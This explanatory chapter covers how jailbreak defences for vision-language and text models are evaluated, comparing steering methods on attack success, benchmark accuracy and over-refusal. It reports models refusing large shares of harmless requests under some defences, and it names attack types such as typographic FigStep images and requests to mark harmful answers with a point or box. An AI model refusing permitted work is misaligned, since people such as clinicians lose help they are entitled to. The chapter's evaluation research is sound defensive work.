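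Researchers usually measure accuracy with public question sets. GQA has short questions about photographs, ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions on school science, and MME has yes-or-no questions. MM-Vet has 218 open-ended questions, and a language model grades the answers.

Short-answer tests can miss damage to longer answers. ASTRA subtracts a harmful direction from the model's hidden state. When Park and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-OneVision, the score on GQA, a short-answer test, fell only from 62.8 to 62.3. The score on MM-Vet, which includes longer answers, fell from 52.8 to 37.1, and its knowledge and text generation scores fell by about half.

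MM-Vet is also small. Each question is worth about 0.46 points, so a fall from 30.5 to 29.3 amounts to fewer than three questions. The subscores are even less precise. ASTRA appeared to raise the maths score from 38.1 to 50.0, but that category seems to have only about 26 questions, so three more correct answers would explain the rise. A developer should compare answers question by question and count how many improved and how many got worse, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

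Counting refusals is necessary too, but it misses poor answers. In an example from Park and colleagues, a user asks LLaVA-1.5 whether the cat or the dog in a picture is larger. With weak steering, the model correctly says the cat. At a steering strength of 0.6, it begins "It'm difficult to definitively determine" and gives no clear answer, and at 0.8 it refuses. If only refusals are counted, the reply at 0.6 could pass as a success. People or a judge model should therefore compare the defended and undefended answers without knowing which is which.

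To assess speed, the developer needs to measure the wait for the first word as well as the total time. On LLaVA-1.5, MoRAS generates about 25 tokens of image summary and trial answer before the real answer starts. If the model takes 0.1 seconds to process an input and 0.02 seconds to generate each token, the first word appears after about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.1. Measuring only tokens per second over a long answer would mostly hide this delay.

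Set-up time matters to operators who update their models often. On one H200 GPU, preparing MoRAS for LLaVA-1.5 took 1.4 minutes and AutoSteer took 36. ASTRA took nearly eight hours, almost all of it spent making altered images.

### Comparing defences across models

Park and colleagues tested several defences on the same models with the same judge. The table shows some of their results, with ASR in percent. The "written safety prompt" is a fixed warning added to every request.

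| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B: ASR on SPA-VL | ASR on FigStep | MM-Vet | LLaVA-OneVision-7B: ASR on SPA-VL | ASR on FigStep | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 59.3 | 30.5 | 15.1 | 22.0 | 52.8 |
| Written safety prompt | 32.4 | 52.0 | 29.5 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 47.8 |
| ECSO | 23.4 | 37.4 | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 52.4 |
| ETA | 17.0 | 7.8 | 30.4 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 52.1 |
| AutoSteer | 8.3 | 55.0 | 29.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 47.5 |
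| ASTRA | 41.5 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 37.1 |
| MoRAS | 7.6 | 2.8 | 30.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 50.8 |

In tests on LLaVA-1.5, AutoSteer cut the attack success rate on SPA-VL from 47.2% to 8.3% but barely reduced it on FigStep. ASTRA worked well on FigStep but poorly on SPA-VL. Park and colleagues attribute the poor results to attacks that did not resemble the examples each method learned from.

The ranking also changed with the model. On LLaVA-OneVision, AutoSteer stopped slightly more attacks than MoRAS but lowered the MM-Vet score by 5.3 points, compared with 2.0 for MoRAS. On a third model, InternLM-XComposer-2.5, both ETA and the written safety prompt did slightly better than MoRAS on FigStep.

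Park and colleagues were comparing their own method, MoRAS, with its rivals, but they did tune ASTRA, trying four layers and a range of strengths to find a low attack success rate on FigStep with little loss on MM-Vet. They chose a strength of 50 on LLaVA-OneVision, compared with 5 on LLaVA-1.5. A lower strength would probably have kept more of the MM-Vet score but stopped fewer attacks, so the score of 37.1 applies to only one setting of ASTRA.

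The *SafeSteer* paper also tested ASTRA and ETA on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its authors had a method of their own to promote as well.

| Test on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Park and colleagues: no defence | ASTRA | ETA | *SafeSteer*: no defence | ASTRA | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on FigStep | 59.3% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 97.5% | 5.0% | 47.5% |
| ASR on altered pixels | 43.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% | 50.0% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
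| MM-Vet score | 30.5 | 29.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 | 25.3 | 27.3 |

The two papers differ on which defence works better against FigStep. Park and colleagues used all 500 FigStep requests, with MD-Judge as the judge, while *SafeSteer* used only 40 requests, all about illegal activities, with GPT-4o as the judge. These differences could explain much of the gap between the results, including the very different rates for the undefended model.

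In both papers, ASTRA lowered the MM-Vet score more than ETA did. But the two papers' scores for the same undefended model differ by 2.4 points, which is more than the drop caused by most of these defences. MM-Vet scores are therefore comparable only within one paper, as differences from that paper's undefended model.

The papers also give different impressions of ASTRA's speed. In the tests by Park and colleagues, ASTRA generated more tokens per second than any other defence. In the *SafeSteer* tests, an MM-Vet answer took 2.52 seconds with ASTRA, 4.27 with ETA and 1.71 with no defence. Both results can be right, because seconds per answer also depend on the answer's length.

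The largest hidden cost in the comparison appeared in refusals. Park and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 harmless requests with alarming wording:

| Defence | XSTest requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused | Change in MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 23.4% | – |
| Written safety prompt | 46.0% | 72.6% | −1.0 |
| ETA | 15.6% | 35.9% | −0.1 |
| AutoSteer | 62.4% | 89.3% | −1.2 |
| ASTRA | 5.4% | 24.2% | −1.5 |
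| MoRAS | 7.2% | 27.7% | 0.0 |

AutoSteer lowered the MM-Vet score less than ASTRA did. However, it made the model refuse most of the harmless requests in both sets, while ASTRA hardly changed the refusal rate. AutoSteer's probe was trained on requests with openly harmful text, so alarming words may have triggered it.

### PatchBench: harmless requests close to real failures

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) developed a more systematic test of this problem for text models. They gave 15,314 harmful prompts to eight models and looked for responses that gave usable harmful help. After filtering and ranking the responses automatically, they reviewed the worst by hand and kept 50 failures for each model.

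For each failure, a language model writes 29 similar prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspelled versions. The other ten are harmless. Five of them have the same structure as the original, and five use its most alarming words. If the failure were a request for instructions to build a weapon, the first kind might ask for instructions to build a bookshelf, and the second might ask when armies first used the weapon.

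A good defence makes the model refuse the original prompt and its 19 variants but still answer the ten harmless ones. For one model, that gives 1,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless neighbours. Canesse and colleagues also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They tested constant steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, which sets the strength of two steering vectors separately for each prompt. These are the results for two of the models, in percent:

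| Steering | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU | Gemma 3 4B: harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Constant | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
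| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |

With CAST on Llama, MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell by 26.3 points. An operator who checked only MMLU would conclude that CAST had almost no effect on benign tasks.

The average hides the damage because few exam questions resemble an attack. If a test contains several kinds of request, the overall change is

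$$\Delta_{\text{average}} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the test made up of kind $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the change on that kind. Suppose that a defence lowers the share of answers by 26.3 points on requests that resemble attacks and has no effect on others. If one request in 400 resembles an attack, the overall share falls by 26.3/400, or about 0.07 points. For a nurse who asks about overdoses all day, nearly every request may be of the affected kind.

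Conversely, a defence can lower accuracy without causing many refusals. With AlphaSteer, Gemma still answered 94.8% of the harmless neighbours, but its MMLU accuracy fell by 10.2 points. The neighbour test checks only whether the model refuses, so a wrong or confused answer counts as a success. A full evaluation needs both tests and should also grade the model's answers to the neighbours for correctness.

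The two kinds of harmless neighbour, prompts with alarming words and prompts with the same structure as an attack, help to find the cause of over-refusal. AlphaSteer on Llama refused few of the prompts with alarming words but many of those with the same structure as an attack. CAST on Gemma refused more of the prompts with alarming words. A developer who knows which kind the model wrongly refuses can add more prompts of that kind to the benign training data.

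The numbers depend on which model writes the neighbours. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, Llama with CAST answered 60.6% of the harmless neighbours instead of 70.8%, and Gemma answered 66.4% instead of 76.8%. Canesse and colleagues call the differences between the two generators marginal, but drops of about 10 percentage points are not marginal. The large loss under CAST appears with both generators, so the conclusion holds. Rankings of methods are less dependable across models. On the much larger Llama-4-Scout, CAST preserved 94.6% of harmless answers and AlphaSteer only 74.8%, though CAST also stopped far fewer harmful requests.

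### Over-refusal tests with images

MOSSBench tests over-refusal in vision-language models with 300 harmless requests in three groups. In the first, something in the picture looks dangerous but isn't. In the second, the request mentions harm in order to prevent or oppose it. In the third, the request seems harmful only if the model reads it in a strained way. MOSSBench also includes harmful counterparts, which a model should refuse.

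*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) mainly reports that models that refuse a harmful question in words often comply when the user asks them to mark the answer on the image with a point or box. The researchers fine-tuned two open models to refuse these requests, then used MOSSBench to check for side effects.

A higher refusal rate on both harmful and harmless requests may only mean that the model has become more cautious. To distinguish caution from better judgement, one can use a measure from signal detection theory that Zhang and colleagues applied in their study of blank images:

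$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ is the share of harmless requests refused, and $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If a model becomes more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart, $H$ and $F$ both rise and $d'$ stays about the same. The last column below applies this formula to the published rates:

| Model | Change | Harmless requests refused | Harmful counterparts refused | $d'$ |
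|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 15.3% | 73.8% | 1.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Short safety prompt | 27.7% | 85.2% | 1.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Longer safety prompt | 40.3% | 89.8% | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Fine-tuning | 24.7% | 85.2% | 1.73 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | None | 2.3% | 48.0% | 1.95 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | Fine-tuning | 13.0% | 80.3% | 1.98 |

For each model, sampling error could explain the differences in $d'$. On these requests, the prompts and the fine-tuning seem mainly to have made the models more likely to refuse. Shayegani and colleagues describe the fine-tuned Qwen model as substantially better calibrated than the one with the longer prompt. The short prompt is a fairer comparison because it produced the same refusal rate on harmful requests as fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning's advantage over the short prompt is only three percentage points, or nine requests.

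Fine-tuning did help Qwen distinguish harmful from harmless requests of the kind the training targeted. On VLSU benchmark requests for a point or box, its refusal rate rose from 9.7% to 96.5% for harmful requests, but only from 1.0% to 3.7% for harmless ones.

One of the group's training experiments was an extreme case of the problem with averages. The group left out all the harmless examples that teach the model when to comply. Accuracy on PointArena, a general test of pointing at things in images, fell only from 65.5% to 65.1%, but the share of harmless MOSSBench requests that the model refused rose from 15.3% to 91.3%.

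A set of harmless test requests from the same source as the training data can also understate over-refusal. The main fine-tuned versions of both models refused at most 5.3% of the group's own harmless requests but 9% to 27% of those in MOSSBench. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which covers text, found no clear relationship between its over-refusal scores and those from XSTest. An operator should use at least two test sets and add requests from its own deployment.

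No public set will contain neighbours of the attacks that succeed against a particular system, so a developer should also build a version of PatchBench for images. Each group starts with an attack that worked on the undefended model and then changes one part of it at a time:

| What stays the same | Example of a harmless neighbour | What a refusal would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "How can I make the item in the image?" with a wooden chair | The system reacts to the wording |
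| The photograph | The same photograph of a weapon with a question about its age | The system reacts to the object |
| The layout | The same whiteboard with instructions for a cake | The system reacts to text in images |
| The alarming words | "Shoot!" with a picture of a basketball game | The system ignores the picture |

*DUAL-Bench* (2025) has a test design that could be used for the whiteboard case. It always uses the typed request "Describe the image" and varies the instruction written in the picture, for example between making a bomb and making a cake. It also alters the images slightly to check whether the model responds consistently.

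The harmful side of each group should include reworded questions and other pictures of the same subject. People should check the labels, because a small change to an image can make a harmless pairing of image and question dangerous. Each harmless question should also be run once without an image and once with a blank one, to separate the effect of the picture's content from the effect of attaching any picture. In most of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, an unrelated photograph changed a model's readiness to refuse by about as much as a blank image did.

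### Tracing the trade-off

A defence's settings affect both how well it protects the model and how much it harms performance on benign tasks. The fairest description of a defence is therefore a curve showing the attack success rate and benign performance at each setting.

Steering strength traces one such curve. Park and colleagues replaced the risk score in MoRAS with a fixed value, so that every request to LLaVA-1.5 received the same steering:

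| Steering strength | ASR on SPA-VL | ASR on FigStep | MM-Vet score | ScienceQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.2% | 59.3% | 30.5 | 69.5% |
| 0.25 | 38.1% | 56.4% | 30.1 | 68.6% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 0.6% | 23.9 | 65.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 6.2 | 3.0% |
| Set by the risk score | 7.6% | 2.8% | 30.5 | 69.5% |

The results change abruptly as the strength increases. Nearly all the FigStep attacks stop working between 0.25 and 0.5, and the model becomes almost useless for science questions between 0.5 and 0.75. A developer who tested only the lowest and highest strengths would miss the useful range, so it helps to test several closely spaced strengths where the results change fastest.

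No fixed steering strength gives both the protection and the benign performance in the last row. The risk score improves the tradeoff between them because it applies strong steering mostly to attacks.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found a similar trade-off in newer models. They took a refusal direction from text prompts and used it to steer Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 while the models captioned safe and unsafe images. Stronger steering made Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 refuse more images of both kinds. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the safe images.

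They traced this to a component that images share regardless of their content. In Gemma 3, the hidden states for both safe and unsafe images pointed towards refusal. Subtracting the average hidden state for randomly coloured images removed much of this component and separated safe from unsafe images better. A correction like this can improve the curve, whereas changing the strength only moves the system along it.

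In other studies, $d'$ helps distinguish these two kinds of change. On Llama in the PatchBench results, it is 1.41 without steering, 1.44 with CAST and 1.80 with AlphaSteer. CAST mostly made the model more likely to refuse, while AlphaSteer also made it somewhat better at distinguishing harmful prompts from their harmless neighbours. The value without steering is biased because the test starts from prompts that the model had failed to refuse, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative. That comparison covers only the settings that Canesse and colleagues selected.

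Even without an added defence, models that respond more safely to harmful prompts tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between the two. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for safety training, plots safety against over-refusal on MOSSBench and VLSU for several training sets, which is more useful than reporting a safety score alone.

With gated steering, a developer can test every threshold from one set of stored answers, because each request gets either its steered or its unsteered answer. The developer can generate both answers once, store them with the risk score, and calculate the results for each threshold without running the model again. Each new steering strength needs a new set of steered answers. With scaled steering, the model has to answer again at every setting.

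### Choosing a setting for two services

Suppose a developer has measured three thresholds for a gated defence. The numbers here are invented, and the last two columns count only refusals that the defence adds:

| Threshold | Attacks that succeed | Alarming but harmless requests refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| High | 30% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Middle | 12% | 10% | 0.3% |
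| Low | 6% | 30% | 1% |

A hospital assistant for verified staff receives 100,000 requests, of which 10 are attacks and 20,000 are alarming but harmless. A public image app receives the same number, of which 1,000 are attacks and 1,000 are alarming but harmless. The rates are the same for both services, but the consequences are very different:

| Threshold | Hospital: successful attacks | Wrongful refusals | Public app: successful attacks | Wrongful refusals |
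|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| High | 3 | 680 | 300 | 128 |
| Middle | 1.2 | 2,240 | 120 | 394 |
| Low | 0.6 | 6,800 | 60 | 1,280 |

To choose between neighbouring settings, an operator can divide the extra wrongful refusals by the extra attacks stopped. For the hospital, the high threshold produces about 230 wrongful refusals per attack stopped. Moving to the middle threshold adds 870 for each further attack stopped, and moving from there to the low one adds 7,600. For the public app, the corresponding ratios are about 0.4, 1.5 and 15.

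If both operators consider one successful attack as bad as 300 wrongful refusals, the hospital should choose the high threshold and the public app the low one. They could reasonably use different figures, because refusing a question about an overdose can delay treatment, while refusing to caption a picture is a nuisance. Some attacks are also much worse than others, so an operator may want a lower threshold for requests about weapons than for requests about shoplifting.

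An operator rarely knows how many attacks to expect, so it should check whether its choice of threshold depends on the estimate. If the public app received only 100 attacks, the last step would add about 150 refusals per attack stopped, and the low threshold would still be the right choice. If the hospital received 100 attacks instead of 10, moving to the middle threshold would add only 87 refusals per attack stopped, and the hospital should switch to it. Because its choice depends on the estimate, the hospital has more reason than the app to review a sample of its traffic before setting the threshold.
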